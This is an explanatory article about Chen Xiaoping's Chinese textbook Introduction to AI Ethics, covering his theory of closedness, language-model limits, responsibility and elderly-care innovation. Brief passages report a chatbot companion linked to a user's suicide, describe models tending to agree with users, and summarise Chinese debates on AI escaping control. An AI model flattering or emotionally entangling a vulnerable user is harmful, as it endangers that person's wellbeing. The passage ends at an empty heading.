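# Introduction to AI Ethics (人工智能伦理导引), the Chinese textbook edited by Chen Xiaoping

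## What is the book, who made it and what does it contain?

*Introduction to AI Ethics* (人工智能伦理导引) is a Chinese university textbook on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, edited it, and USTC's press published it in about 2021. AI ethics covers the moral questions raised by building and using AI systems, including what the systems may do with personal data, whether they treat people fairly, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and what happens to workers whose jobs they take over. The subject grew quickly in China after 2017, when the central government included ethics in its national plan for AI.

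There is little on public record about the book, and much more about its editor. USTC's *专家推荐* ("expert recommendations"), a reading list in the online training section of the university's AI ethics website, includes the book as the only entry under "recommended textbook" but gives only its title. The month of publication, the ISBN, the length and the names of any contributors besides Chen remain unconfirmed, as does whether there is a later edition.

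### Chen Xiaoping and the CAAI committee

Chen came to ethics from engineering. *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), an interview by the state news agency Xinhua, introduces him as director of USTC's Robotics Lab. It reports that in 2018 he was assigned to set up an ethics committee within the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the country's only state-level AI association, and draw up ethical guidelines for the field. He still directed the lab in July 2026, when *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) covered a Beijing forum on AI ethics where he spoke.

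In 2020, Chen described in a newspaper how people in experiments reacted to Jia Jia (佳佳), a conversational robot developed by USTC. They did not mistake it for a person, but they did not experience it as a mere object either. Chen took this to mean that a third kind of being, neither human nor thing, might be emerging. Hou (2022) reports this in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese research on AI ethics between July 2017 and January 2021. Hou also reports that Chen argued in a September 2020 article that people usually do not care whether a robot's displayed feelings are real. Chen thought experts could hardly endorse that attitude, and he left open whether society should accept it or try to correct it.

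The committee was slow to start. Hou dates its founding to 26 May 2019, some months after the appointment that Xinhua reports, and Chen's byline on a December 2019 article still describes the committee as "in preparation" (筹). Hou could not confirm any concrete output from it. English-language accounts have sometimes overstated Chen's position. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), for example, describes him as the head of CAAI, but he led its ethics committee. Xinhua names Li Deyi, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as the association's director.

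Chen told Xinhua that the industry's capacity to put ethical guidelines in place lagged far behind its technology. He proposed to develop a whole system of AI ethics, including both guidelines and the mechanisms to carry them out, and outlined three levels. The top level is a basic mission for AI, which should stay the same for a long time. The second is ethical rules, and the third is compulsory codes of practice for particular applications, such as technical norms, product standards and industry regulation. The mission would be to maximize benefit, and especially to solve large social problems such as an aging population, industrial upgrading, unevenly distributed resources and unbalanced economic development.

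This idea of ethics is more ambitious than the one behind most guidelines, which mainly list what developers should avoid. Chen also seems to have held it consistently. In the December 2019 article that Hou summarizes, he gives the mission two sides, prompting AI to do good and preventing it from doing harm, and he used nearly the same formula at the 2026 forum. He would presumably want a textbook to do more than list prohibitions, though readers would have to check the text to know whether this one does.

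### Why a textbook, and was it the first?

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan is primarily an industrial policy that aims to invest heavily in AI and make China the world leader in it. But it uses the word "ethics" about fifteen times, by Hou's count, and lists laws and ethical norms among the "safeguard measures" for the whole strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a comparison of several jurisdictions, explains that the plan set an interim goal of formulating new laws, ethical norms and policies for AI by 2025. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* highlights the plan's reasoning that AI has both a technical and a social side, and that the state has to manage both carefully if AI is to be reliable.

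Several documents followed, most of them in 2019. That April, the China Electronics Standardization Institute published a report on ethical risk, covering privacy, discrimination, misuse, explainability and responsibility in algorithms. It drew on foreign models such as the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had agreed on in California in 2017. In June an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology released eight governance principles. Tencent, the internet company, published a report on the ethics of technology in July, and a group of young scientists issued a declaration in Shanghai in August. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, written in mid-2019, noted that the principles so far lacked legal force, as did such guidelines elsewhere.

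Principles of this kind depend on engineers and officials who know how to apply them, and Chen thought too few did. In his December 2019 article he wrote that scientists, industry and regulators all understood the ethical problems of AI too poorly, and that the norms to deal with them were missing. Teaching is an obvious remedy, and the government came to a similar view, at least officially. In September 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) announced national norms whose six basic requirements include raising ethical literacy. Still, the link between the 2017 plan and this book is an inference about motive. Chen's interview with Xinhua does not mention a textbook, and the book may have begun simply as material for a course at USTC.

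A teacher who wanted to offer such a course in 2020 had plenty of articles to choose from but little other material. Hou mentions a huge number of studies, and many of those the survey highlights are by philosophers and deal with questions not closely related to an engineer's work. Some of these philosophers ask whether an AI system could be a moral subject. Others argue over a proposal by the philosopher JeeLoo Liu to build robots on the Confucian virtues of loyalty, reciprocity and humanity. Still others ask whether humans and machines belong to one continuous whole, as all things do in an old strand of Chinese thought. This material is interesting, but it would not teach a computer science student how a learning algorithm comes to treat people unfairly.

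There was also a national textbook on engineering ethics. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* highlights four priorities that this textbook presents as characteristically Chinese: responsibility over freedom, obligation over rights, the group over the individual, and harmony over conflict. The textbook covers engineering in general, so it left room for a book on AI.

Chen's was not the first Chinese book in the field. Law Press published Guo Rui's *人工智能的伦理和治理* ("The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence", ISBN 9787519745141) in August 2020, and 民商法律网, a website for civil and commercial law, posted a new-book notice for it on 22 September 2020. Guo's publisher presents the book as a systematic treatment of the short-term and long-term ethical problems of AI, but does not call it a textbook. *Introduction to AI Ethics* may therefore still have been the first Chinese university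 textbook devoted to the subject. No available source confirms this, and an earlier set of printed course materials from another university would refute it.

The two books also appear to start from different views of AI. According to its publisher's description, Guo's book emphasizes the "autonomy" of AI, arguing that the technology now takes part so deeply in human decisions that it differs in kind from a tool. Chen stressed in 2021 that the impressive abilities of existing AI do not come entirely from autonomous learning. These claims do not directly contradict each other, because making decisions autonomously is different from learning autonomously. But Guo's book would introduce students to AI as a new kind of actor in society, while Chen's would introduce them to AI techniques and the conditions under which they work.

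### What the book contains

No table of contents was available, so the book's structure has to be inferred from citations. The useful ones are Chen's own. His article *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in the journal *Science and Society* (科学与社会), cites pages 1 to 60 of an edited book from 2021. This is very probably the textbook, because the year fits, the book has an editor, and Chen relies on it for basic explanations of AI, as scientists normally do with their own textbooks. This identification is an inference, and everything in the next two paragraphs depends on it.

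The article cites the book five times, always to pages between 2 and 11. Chen cites pages 2 to 4 when beginning to explain existing AI techniques, and pages 8 and 9 twice in the same explanation, beside short numbered lists. Pages 10 and 11 are cited in a passage on artificial neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most recent AI. Chen cites page 10 again when discussing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That discussion includes the number 362, which is how many options a Go player has at the start (361 points on the board, or a pass).

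The book seems to open with the technology and cover it in some detail. By page 11 it has covered neural networks and, very likely, worked through an example from Go. In this part of the article, Chen sets out what he calls closedness (封闭性), the condition a setting must meet before existing AI can work in it reliably, and the same idea may well appear early in the textbook. Chen cites nothing beyond page 11, yet his reference list gives the range as 1 to 60. Such a range usually marks a self-contained part of a volume, so the first sixty pages may form one chapter or group of chapters on how AI works, perhaps by Chen himself.

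Chen does not cite the book again in the article after discussing AlphaGo Zero. When he turns to ethical risk and innovation, he cites his other work: a 2019 paper on the architecture of an AI ethics system, the September 2020 article in the journal *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究), and a 2021 interview on what he calls Gong-Yi innovation (公义创新), a model of innovation that aims at both economic and social benefit. I think the most likely explanation is that authors tend to cite the place where they first made a point, and Chen had made these points elsewhere. It could also be that the textbook says little on these matters, or that other people wrote the chapters on them.

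It is therefore unclear how the book balances technical and ethical material. USTC's reading list includes it with Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a classic on duties to future generations, and a Chinese translation of Peter-Paul Verbeek's work on how designed objects shape moral conduct. Several papers on the list deal with value-sensitive design, a method for building ethical values into a technology during its design. One is by Jeroen van den Hoven, the Delft philosopher who says in the Xinhua article that the United States and Europe should cooperate more with China in research on AI ethics. Other papers are technical, including one from 2021 on training fairer learning systems. The list also includes *The Great Demographic Reversal*, a book on aging populations, a subject related to Chen's article of the same year, which ends with a proposal for the care of the elderly.

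Chen's articles are the best available guide to the textbook, but they are better evidence for its technical opening than for what it says about ethics and governance. The link to the opening is fairly direct, because the articles cite those pages for the same explanations. The only link to the ethics and governance material is that Chen wrote the articles and edited the book at about the same time, and the contributors' views may differ from Chen's.

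Chen's views were also changing in these years. Hou notes that in December 2019 he wanted separate departments for technical and ethics research. By September 2020 he had replaced that proposal with the shift to Gong-Yi innovation. A chapter drafted in early 2020 could easily reflect the earlier proposal.

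## What does it say AI can do, and where do the risks lie?

Chen's account of AI begins with closedness. A setting is closed when the system's model or its training data covers everything relevant that can happen in it. This idea is almost certainly in the textbook as well as in Chen's articles, because Chen (2024) cites the textbook for the claim that AI cannot be reliable in settings that are not closed, and for his reading of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. That paper, *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新*, is about using large language models in manufacturing. The textbook's own wording remains unchecked, so the argument below comes from Chen's articles.

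### Closedness and two kinds of technique

Chen divides AI techniques into two families. Brute-force methods (强力法) search or reason over a model that people have written down. They include formal reasoning, automated planning and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. Training methods (训练法) adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs fit the data. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, belong to this family.

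A brute-force system needs a complete description of its setting that is also what Chen calls logically well-formed, meaning that it explicitly states every relation that matters to the reasoning. The system's conclusions then follow from its premises, and a person can trace how. If the description leaves something out, the conclusion can be false even when the reasoning is flawless. For example, a scheduling program whose model omits machine breakdowns will produce valid schedules that the factory cannot keep.

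A trained system needs data that represent the situations it will encounter. Chen holds that nobody can collect enough data for a setting that is not closed. He also thinks that training does not currently give a system logical reliability, which he defines as true inputs always leading to true outputs.

Closedness is a property of the setting, and people can sometimes create it. According to Chen's 2024 article, a domain is closed once a standard language describes it without leaving any uncertainty. Engineers can then build a knowledge base from which a program can decide, for any conditions *c* and any goal *g* stated in that language, whether *g* holds if *c* does. Few workplaces would meet this test, and Chen accepts that a manufacturer may have to change its equipment, its processes and the way it organizes production to do so.

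### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games and became much stronger than any human player. Chen nevertheless uses it as an example of a machine that largely did not teach itself.

The classical theory of planning defines the value of taking action *a* in state *s* as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that the action leads to state s′, V is the value of that state, and γ discounts future value. The sum runs over all possible next states. In Go, what happens after a move depends on the opponent, and no program can fully predict how its opponent will play. T is therefore unknown, which is why Chen considers the game not closed.

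AlphaGo Zero uses a different definition:

Q(s, a) = (1 / N(s, a)) Σ V(s′)

N is the number of times the program's search has tried the move, the sum runs over the positions those trials reached, and V is now an estimate of the chance of winning from each position. The formula no longer contains T. The program gets its estimates by playing against itself, so it does not need a model of the opponent. Chen calls this the first successful case of making a setting closed.

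The scale of the search also matters to the argument. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself and ran 1,600 simulations before each move, or roughly nine trillion simulations if a game lasts about 200 moves. Learning shaped the network that guided this search, but people supplied the exact rules, the search procedure and the new definition of value. This is the best way to understand the conclusion in Chen's 2021 article that the impressive abilities of existing AI do not come entirely from autonomous learning.

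The 29 million games were played in the longer of two training runs that DeepMind described in its 2017 paper. The program from that run beat Master, its strongest predecessor, by 89 games to 11. The program from the shorter run, of 4.9 million games, achieved the better-known score of 100 to 0 against the older version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Chen's conclusion seems right, but part of the reasoning needs a qualification. The program plays both sides in its training games, so its estimates still depend on how it plays, though not on how its human opponent plays. Go is also unusually easy to close, because its rules are exact and a computer can simulate them with very little computation, whereas no such simulator exists for a hospital ward.

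### Large language models

Chen extended the argument to language models in papers from 2023 onwards. In the 2024 article he explains them with a corpus of two sentences: "I want to go online, please open the browser", with probability 0.6, and "I want to listen to songs, please open the speaker", with probability 0.4. (Chinese uses the same verb for both.) Given "I want to listen to songs, please open", a model trained on this corpus will always continue with "speaker". It uses only the strength of association between words, without knowing what a speaker is.

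Chen turns this picture into a small formal theory with three axioms. The first is that strengths of association are numbers from 0 to 1. The second is that a candidate word at least as strongly associated as its rival with every element of the context is also at least as strongly associated with the whole context. The third is that the model picks the word with the strongest association, although he allows this rule to vary between applications. He thinks the theory explains pre-training and prompting, but fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a model with human feedback, remains a black box to him.

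The evidence for the limits of these models comes from other people's tests, which Chen matches to three axioms from the logic of knowledge:

| Requirement | Formal statement | Test that a model failed |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows is true | Kp ⊃ p | Asked to count 27 negation signs in front of a proposition, it answered 28 |
| It knows what it knows | Kp ⊃ KKp | Asked how many 6-yuan toys a child can buy with 21 + 15 yuan, it answered 5 and then correctly calculated 6 |
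| It knows what it does not know | ¬Kp ⊃ K¬Kp | Asked for subsets of a list of even numbers that add up to 37, it kept offering answers, though none exist |

Another of his examples shows what he means by well-formed language. In June 2024 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked a model how many crossings a farmer needs to take two chickens over a river in a boat that holds one person and two animals. The model answered at least five, but one is enough. Chen says the model failed because the question never states that the farmer is a person and the chickens are animals. Ordinary language is full of such gaps, which people fill without noticing.

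Chen disagrees with researchers who say that bigger models and more training will fix all these problems. He argues that a model's "reasoning" differs in kind from logical reasoning, and that because natural language is not closed, no amount of data can supply the missing logic. He cites the textbook for this point, among others.

Chen's solution is to use the language model only for translation. Engineers first close a part of an industry and rebuild its knowledge in the standard language. They then train a model to translate the user's request into that language, and a brute-force reasoner they have verified solves the problem. An engineer who knows the industry checks every translation. Chen admits that one gap remains, since both the model and the engineer can get the translation wrong.

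### Do current models break the condition?

The test failures that Chen relies on date from 2023 and 2024. Leading models now solve far harder problems in mathematics and programming, so these failures are no longer good evidence of what language models cannot do. Chen can partly answer this objection, because he counts a program as logically reliable on a task only if it is always right, and a model that is usually right still fails that standard. But he also predicted that training could not give models logical ability, and on any ordinary understanding of "logical ability" he was wrong.

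Zhang Liying's *大语言模型推理机制探索*, a philosopher's analysis of how large language models reason, now looks closer to the truth. Zhang agrees with Chen that the models predict words by association and that their reasoning is basically pattern matching. But Zhang still counts this as a kind of reasoning, one that works upwards from language, whereas human reasoning works down from rules. Zhang also proposes ways to improve it, including external standards for judging the results.

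Some recent progress fits Chen's theory well. Mathematics and programming are largely closed because a computer can often check an answer with a proof checker or a set of tests. A model that writes proofs for a checker even resembles Chen's design for industry, except that the model now does the reasoning, which Chen wanted to reserve for the brute-force part.

Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves on websites and company systems, are harder for Chen to accommodate. Nobody has a complete description of the internet or a data set that represents everything an agent may find there, yet agents often succeed at such tasks. Closedness has therefore been a poor guide to where AI is useful. It holds up better as a condition for guarantees, which may be the more important claim for a book on ethics. If nobody can list what may happen in a setting, nobody can show in advance that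 an agent will always behave well there, however good its record is.

### Three worries and Chen's answers

In his December 2019 article, which Hou summarizes, Chen discusses three worries about AI. One is that the technology will escape control and AI will rule over people. Chen considers this impossible in the short term because experts in AI research have not predicted it and there is no firm evidence that it will happen. In the long term, he thinks people must face the risk through scientific research rather than speculation.

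The appeal to experts was weak even in 2019. The Asilomar principles, developed by researchers, had already called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI. They show that some experts shared the concern, though they do not predict that AI will rule.

Another worry is misuse, where immature technology or a lack of ethical control harms users, for instance through loss of privacy or unfair treatment. Chen grants that this is already happening, but says new industries usually have such problems early on. He argues that only further development of the technology and the industry will remove them, and that slowing the industry down would delay the solution.

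The last worry is that wide use of AI will damage society, above all that many people will lose their jobs and not find new ones quickly. Chen answers that much simple, mechanical work goes against human nature and that firms already struggle to fill such jobs. He attributes unemployment to industries relocating and productivity rising, and concludes that the use of AI is now unavoidable. This is his least satisfying answer, because a shortage of people willing to do dull work in one place does not help a worker who loses a job in another, and calling a change unavoidable leaves open who should bear the harm.

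### Why the harms happen

Chen gives a more developed explanation in the 2021 article, which traces widely discussed problems such as the loss of privacy to three causes: codes of practice lag behind the technology, people are poor at predicting its long-term effects, and the traditional way of designing technology doesn't take ethical consequences into account, a flaw Chen calls ethical non-closedness.

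The last of these extends the idea of closedness. To make a system work, an engineer decides which factors count and ignores the rest. The engineer of a delivery app might include distance, traffic and the customer's waiting time, but leave out how tired the riders are. The app can do exactly what its designer intended and still cause harm. A setting that is closed for technical purposes can still be open for ethical ones, so better engineering in the usual sense will not necessarily help.

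This is in tension with what Chen wrote in 2019. If the fault lies in the design method, an industry that grows while keeping that method will reproduce the fault. The 2021 article goes further and identifies Schumpeterian innovation, in which firms bring new combinations to market for profit, as the deeper cause of many ethical risks. On that view, growth alone cannot solve the problem. It is unclear which position the textbook takes.

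### Jia Jia and attachment to machines

People's reactions to USTC's robot Jia Jia are a good example of a long-term effect that is hard to predict. Hou reports that Chen, in his September 2020 article, expected that some of the public might soon accept robots that interact emotionally. His question of whether to accept or correct people's indifference to what a robot really feels would then become a practical one.

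Chinese philosophers disagreed on related points. Hou describes Fu Changzhen's argument that a robot's emotions are probably only reactions to situations, and that robots lack the sense of responsibility people get from empathy. Dai Yibin agreed that robots cannot be moral agents, but thought one might deserve moral consideration if it had learned language and a person had formed a meaningful relationship with it, as could happen with a robot that looks after an old person.

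Chen's question has since become more urgent. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a Fudan University report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, discusses a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues argue that the danger in such a case comes from the relationship itself, as repeated exchanges change how the user thinks and feels, and that a technical fix cannot simply remove it.

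Chen's account of language models suggests one reason this could happen. In the 2024 article, he says that a model agrees with whatever its users tell it, because it has no meanings of its own that could conflict with theirs. That is too strong, since current models do contradict people, but a companion that tends to agree could be dangerous for someone in distress. Chen treats the trait mainly as the reason language models are so easy to use.

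### The dispute over loss of control

Chen's view that AI will not rule people any time soon was one of several in China at the time. Yuan Wei, a Marxist philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, went further in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, submitted in October 2020. Yuan argued that AI is a product of human practice and cannot engage in practice, so it will never surpass people across the board or rule them. In Yuan's view, whether AI benefits or harms people depends on how they use it, and ultimately on a society's mode of production. Chen left the long-term question open, but in his 2021 article he, like Yuan, looked for the root of AI's harms in the economy.

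In *人工智能风险研究*, Wang Yanyu (2020) took the danger more seriously, warning that the risks of strong AI would be hard to contain with existing governance because ethical constraints fail, companies do not regulate themselves effectively, and no area is off limits to innovation. Wang wanted the study of AI risk to become a field in its own right.

Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues offer the clearest contrast with Chen in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, published in 2021, the same year as the textbook. They identify three sources of danger in artificial general intelligence (AGI): models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They propose assessing an AGI system by its abilities, motives and behavior. During research, developers should make models interpretable, verify the theory behind them and strictly limit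 the system's basic values. Once the system is in use, they should select its motives, give it human values and guard against misuse.

Both sides regard trained models as unreliable and hard to explain. Chen infers that people should use them only in closed settings, while Liu and colleagues ask what happens if a much more capable system has the same defects. Their appeal to consciousness is the weaker part of their case, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. But their attention to motives fills a gap in Chen's approach, because his closedness test assesses whether a system will do its task correctly and helps little with a competent system that pursues the wrong aim.

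Chen could have made a better argument from closedness than by appealing to experts. If AI works only in settings that people have prepared for it, people can contain it by choosing which settings to prepare. But that argument would have become much weaker once agents began to work in settings that nobody had closed, and even an unreliable agent can do damage.

Opinion in China has changed since then, though not all in one direction. Yang and colleagues write in their 2026 report that superintelligence is becoming a real problem rather than an imagined one, and they call the habit of treating AI as a mere tool short-sighted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a significant victory for a group that had long warned of catastrophic risks. Regulators have been slower to take up the concern. According to Asia Society's *Reporting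 Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, they still concentrate on information security and on keeping AI-generated content within state rules, and proposals based on loss of control are unlikely to influence them much.

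## Who is responsible, and how should AI be governed?

Chen argues that AI ethics should make AI do good as well as stop it from doing harm, because ethics in general covers both what people should do and what they should not. He made this argument at a forum in Hangzhou, apparently in 2021, which the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarizes. The account here has to rely on that talk and his articles instead of the textbook.

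If AI ethics is only a list of prohibitions, a company that makes a harmless photo filter has met its obligations, even if nobody is building the things that frail old people need. Under Chen's mission, that neglect is itself an ethical problem. A duty to do good is hard to enforce, though. A regulator can test whether an app leaks personal data, but cannot easily say who is at fault when a useful product doesn't exist. Chen's proposals for who should bear this duty changed between 2019 and 2021.

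### The 2019 loop and the 2020 revision

In December 2019 Chen proposed a "panoramic, dynamic view of AI ethics" (人工智能伦理全景动态观). As Hou describes it, the view starts with a mission, from which ethical principles and detailed rules follow. Researchers work under those rules, companies turn the results into products, and the products create new social demand, which gives researchers their next problems. Chen wanted two kinds of research body, one to develop technology that complies with the rules and another to write and improve the rules.

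Chen believes people are poor at predicting the long-term effects of technology. The loop has an advantage over a fixed code here, because a standing ethics body could revise its rules as those effects appear. But the scheme relies on companies to pass social needs back to researchers, and companies hear mostly from people who can pay, a bias that nothing in Hou's description corrects.

Chen's September 2020 article in *Philosophical Research* seems to address the problem. Its title refers to six issues concerning the goals, tasks and paths of building AI ethics, but neither Hou nor any other accessible source lists them. Hou reports that Chen dropped the separate research bodies in favor of Gong-Yi innovation, which Chen thought could also accommodate different cultural traditions. He had apparently come to think that how companies innovate matters more than how research is organized.

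### Who answers for harm?

Chen told Xinhua that the more capable AI becomes, the more responsibility falls on those who use it. He did not say whether he meant companies, their customers or both.

Chen was more specific in the Hangzhou talk, where he separated research from application. He classed the study of deep learning algorithms as research, because ordinary people cannot use an algorithm directly. He classed developing products, such as a neural network trained on data from a particular field, as application. He argued that research and its direct results are usually value-neutral while applications are not, so regulators should treat them differently. Chen's 2021 article quotes dictionary definitions of "technology" that match this distinction.

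On this view, most of the responsibility would fall on the companies that develop and sell products, and regulators would write compulsory codes for each field. Researchers would be largely free. This is reasonable for a general method of training networks, which has countless uses. It works less well for a large language model, which can be both a research result and a product, especially if the developer publishes it for anyone to run. Some research also has a harmful purpose from the start, such as a method for identifying members of a minority by their faces. Chen says "usually", which allows for such cases, but regulators would need a way to recognize them. USTC's reading list even includes a 2020 paper by Piao Yi, Ye Bin and Xu Fei that, according to its title, examines the "value non-neutrality" of AI by analyzing algorithms.

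A learning system may cause harm that neither its designer nor its user could foresee, so blaming either seems unfair. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it raises the question of whether a machine could bear some of the responsibility. *On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper from Shanghai University's philosophy department, finds many difficulties both in treating machines as slaves, which leaves all responsibility with people, and in treating them as moral agents. It favors a hybrid view, which extends the idea of an agent to include machines and then assigns responsibility to all the parties connected with them.

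Other Chinese philosophers disagree about how much agency a machine has. According to Hou, Duan Weiwen calls current systems "pseudo-subjects" because they only imitate agency, and wants to distinguish responsibility for designing a system from responsibility for controlling it. Wu Tongli argues that an AI should be recognized as a moral agent if it can judge situations independently and adjust its rules to them.

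Chen has made no known statement on whether a machine can be responsible for its actions. His remarks on the robot Jia Jia concerned only how people experience it. His theory of AI suggests that machines can't be responsible, since a system that picks words by association, without knowing what they refer to, can hardly understand a duty.

Closedness also narrows the responsibility gap. If AI is reliable only in closed settings, a company that uses it in an open one should expect failures, even if it cannot predict which, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that the particular accident was unforeseeable. Chen does not appear to draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from his premises and would be a useful rule to teach engineers.

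### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, might remedy the design tradition that Chen blames for some of AI's harms. Designers first work out whom a product will affect, including people who will never use it, and which values are at stake for them. They also interview and observe those people, and study how particular technical features support or obstruct those values. They go back and forth between these inquiries while the design can still change. For a delivery app, the designers would have to measure riders' tiredness, and they might change the program so that it never assigns a delivery time that a rider can meet only by speeding.

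The method makes conflicts between values visible but doesn't resolve them. At the Hangzhou forum, Xin Yao, a computer scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, explained that even different measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same system, and that making a model fairer can make it less accurate. Yao's solution is to train models on several objectives at once. This can give a company several models that balance accuracy and fairness differently, but somebody still has to choose one.

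Public opinion offers only limited guidance on AI design. In *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng surveyed people in China about the values they care about in AI. Respondents cared most about transparency, followed by fair algorithms, protection of jobs and clear responsibility. They showed little concern about information security or ecological damage. Answers differed significantly by age and education, but not by gender or occupation. A designer who followed this ranking would neglect security, and one who consulted mainly young graduates might get a different ranking.

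Chen has little connection to value-sensitive design. His 2021 article cites Noëmi Manders-Huits's paper *What Values in Design?*, which criticizes the method for lacking both a clear way to identify the people affected and an ethical theory for settling conflicts between values. There is no confirmation that the textbook covers the method, though it would be a natural topic.

### Why Chen blames the innovation system

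A designer who has done all this still works for a company that needs to make money. Chen said in Hangzhou that adding ethical constraints to the present system of innovation can solve "simple" ethical problems such as algorithmic fairness and data security. He thinks it does not help with "deep" problems, where commerce and ethics inherently conflict.

Another speaker, Liu Xiao of McGill University, gave an example of this distinction. The journalist Karen Hao had argued that Facebook lacked a sincere motive to stop its algorithms from recommending false or extremist content, because its business depended on keeping users engaged. If Hao was right, better design methods would not have been enough, since Facebook would have had to give up some of its revenue. Companies also have power over the people they employ to raise ethical concerns. Liu mentioned that Google dismissed the AI ethics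 researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute with managers over a paper.

Chen grants that Schumpeterian innovation is efficient, satisfies users and produces tax revenue, but he objects that it serves needs only where there is enough profit, which excludes much elderly care and long-term employment. He adds that it may widen digital divides, harden class differences and contribute to a "low-desire society", in which many people no longer want much from life. He concludes that the innovation system causes more ethical problems, and more serious ones, than technology does.

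The point about neglected needs is convincing, because a firm that depends on sales has little reason to serve people who cannot pay. The comparison between technology and the innovation system is much weaker, because Chen offers no way to separate the harm each does. Governments and armies have also developed dangerous technology without seeking a profit. The 2021 article's abstract presents these limits of Schumpeterian innovation as a discovery, but economists have studied the failures of markets for about a century. Chen's use of these limits to explain the ethics of AI may be new.

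### Gong-Yi innovation and the care of the elderly

In its summary, the Berggruen Institute translates Chen's alternative, apparently Gong-Yi innovation, as innovation "for the sake of public justice". It would combine market and non-market factors in a just way. Chen explains "just" as refining, integrating and upgrading what is effective in the market and in human nature. This explanation is vague and differs from the usual meaning of justice, which concerns what people owe one another and how they share benefits and burdens.

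The hardest thing to explain is what would drive such innovation if profit did not. Chen's 2021 article proposes ways to construct a "dynamic mechanism" for this purpose, but its abstract does not describe them. One clue is that the article cites Siobhan O'Mahony's 2002 dissertation on community-managed software projects. Volunteers and company employees often work together on such projects, and companies contribute partly because they use the software themselves. Chen may regard this as evidence that people and firms will create useful things without selling them directly. The same motives might not produce home care, because each hour of care takes someone's time, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing.

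Chen's main example is care of the elderly, and the need is large. China had about 310 million people aged 60 or over in 2024, or 22% of the population, according to official figures that Zhu Hui and Wu Zirui cite in *人工智能+中国式养老的理论转向、算法风险与赋能路径*, an article on AI and elderly care. *银发无界* (Feng Runhuan and Xu Tongcan, 2026), a Tsinghua University report with funding from the company Xiaocheng Group, supports Chen's view that the market serves many of these people poorly. Feng and Xu find that China has grown old before growing rich, that services and the ability to pay are uneven between city and countryside, and that much of the demand for care stays within families and never becomes demand for paid services.

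Chen says in his abstract that his solution illustrates the "tremendous potential and effectiveness" of Gong-Yi innovation, but he doesn't say there what the solution is. By his definition, it would presumably combine commercial products, such as robots and monitoring devices, with help from relatives or neighbors and perhaps public money. This would suit the situation Feng and Xu describe, because so much care already takes place outside the market. But a proposal can show potential at most, and someone would have to try the solution and compare the results with those of ordinary care to show that it is effective.

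Chen's own theory of AI also creates a difficulty for home robots. A private home is one of the least closed settings. People leave things on the floor, visitors arrive, and an old person's health can change overnight. If closedness is necessary for reliability, a home robot can be reliable only at a few tasks in carefully prepared conditions, and people will have to do the rest. Chen has a professional stake in home robots. The Berggruen Institute's *Humanistic Machines* describes bringing robots into Chinese households as his team's ultimate goal.

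An AI product meant to meet a social need can still make its users' lives worse. Cun Hongbin, Yang Zengwei and Deng Yujun (2025), in *责任伦理视域下人工智能养老服务的伦理风险及其化解路径*, analyzed research papers and 80 news items about AI in elderly care. They describe devices that don't suit old people's habits and leave them confused and frustrated. They argue that cold treatment by machines can then make old people lose faith in traditional family care and weaken children's duty toward their parents. Because the study is based on what people write about these risks, it doesn't measure how common the harms are.

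### Who decides, who pays and why firms would join

Gong-Yi innovation requires someone to decide what counts as a social benefit. Chen speaks of the changes that "humankind" needs, which suggests more agreement than there is. An old person may want to stay at home without cameras, while a worried daughter wants constant monitoring and a local government wants to spend less. Chen's openness to different cultural traditions may let communities decide differently, but it provides no procedure for settling a dispute within a family or a town.

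Chen also does not appear to have said who would pay. Taxes on profitable innovation could fund care for people who cannot afford it, and he mentions that the present system generates tax revenue. But governments can already do this. If the state pays a fair price for the care of poor pensioners, profit-seeking firms will have a reason to provide it without a new model of innovation. This is a serious problem for Chen's argument. His claim that ethical constraints cannot resolve deep conflicts doesn't answer it, because a subsidy is not a constraint. He could reply that firms would still neglect anything the contract failed to specify, such as kindness, and that motives other than profit matter most there.

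Whether firms would take part depends on the missing mechanism. Chen cannot assume that companies will volunteer, since he thinks commerce and ethics conflict at a deep level. Liu Xiao suggested instead changing who holds power in the market. She wants to explore new ways of governing data that would break large companies' monopolies, help new AI companies grow and give users more control. That would make existing competition work better but would not, by itself, help people with no money to spend.

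### Chen and official policy

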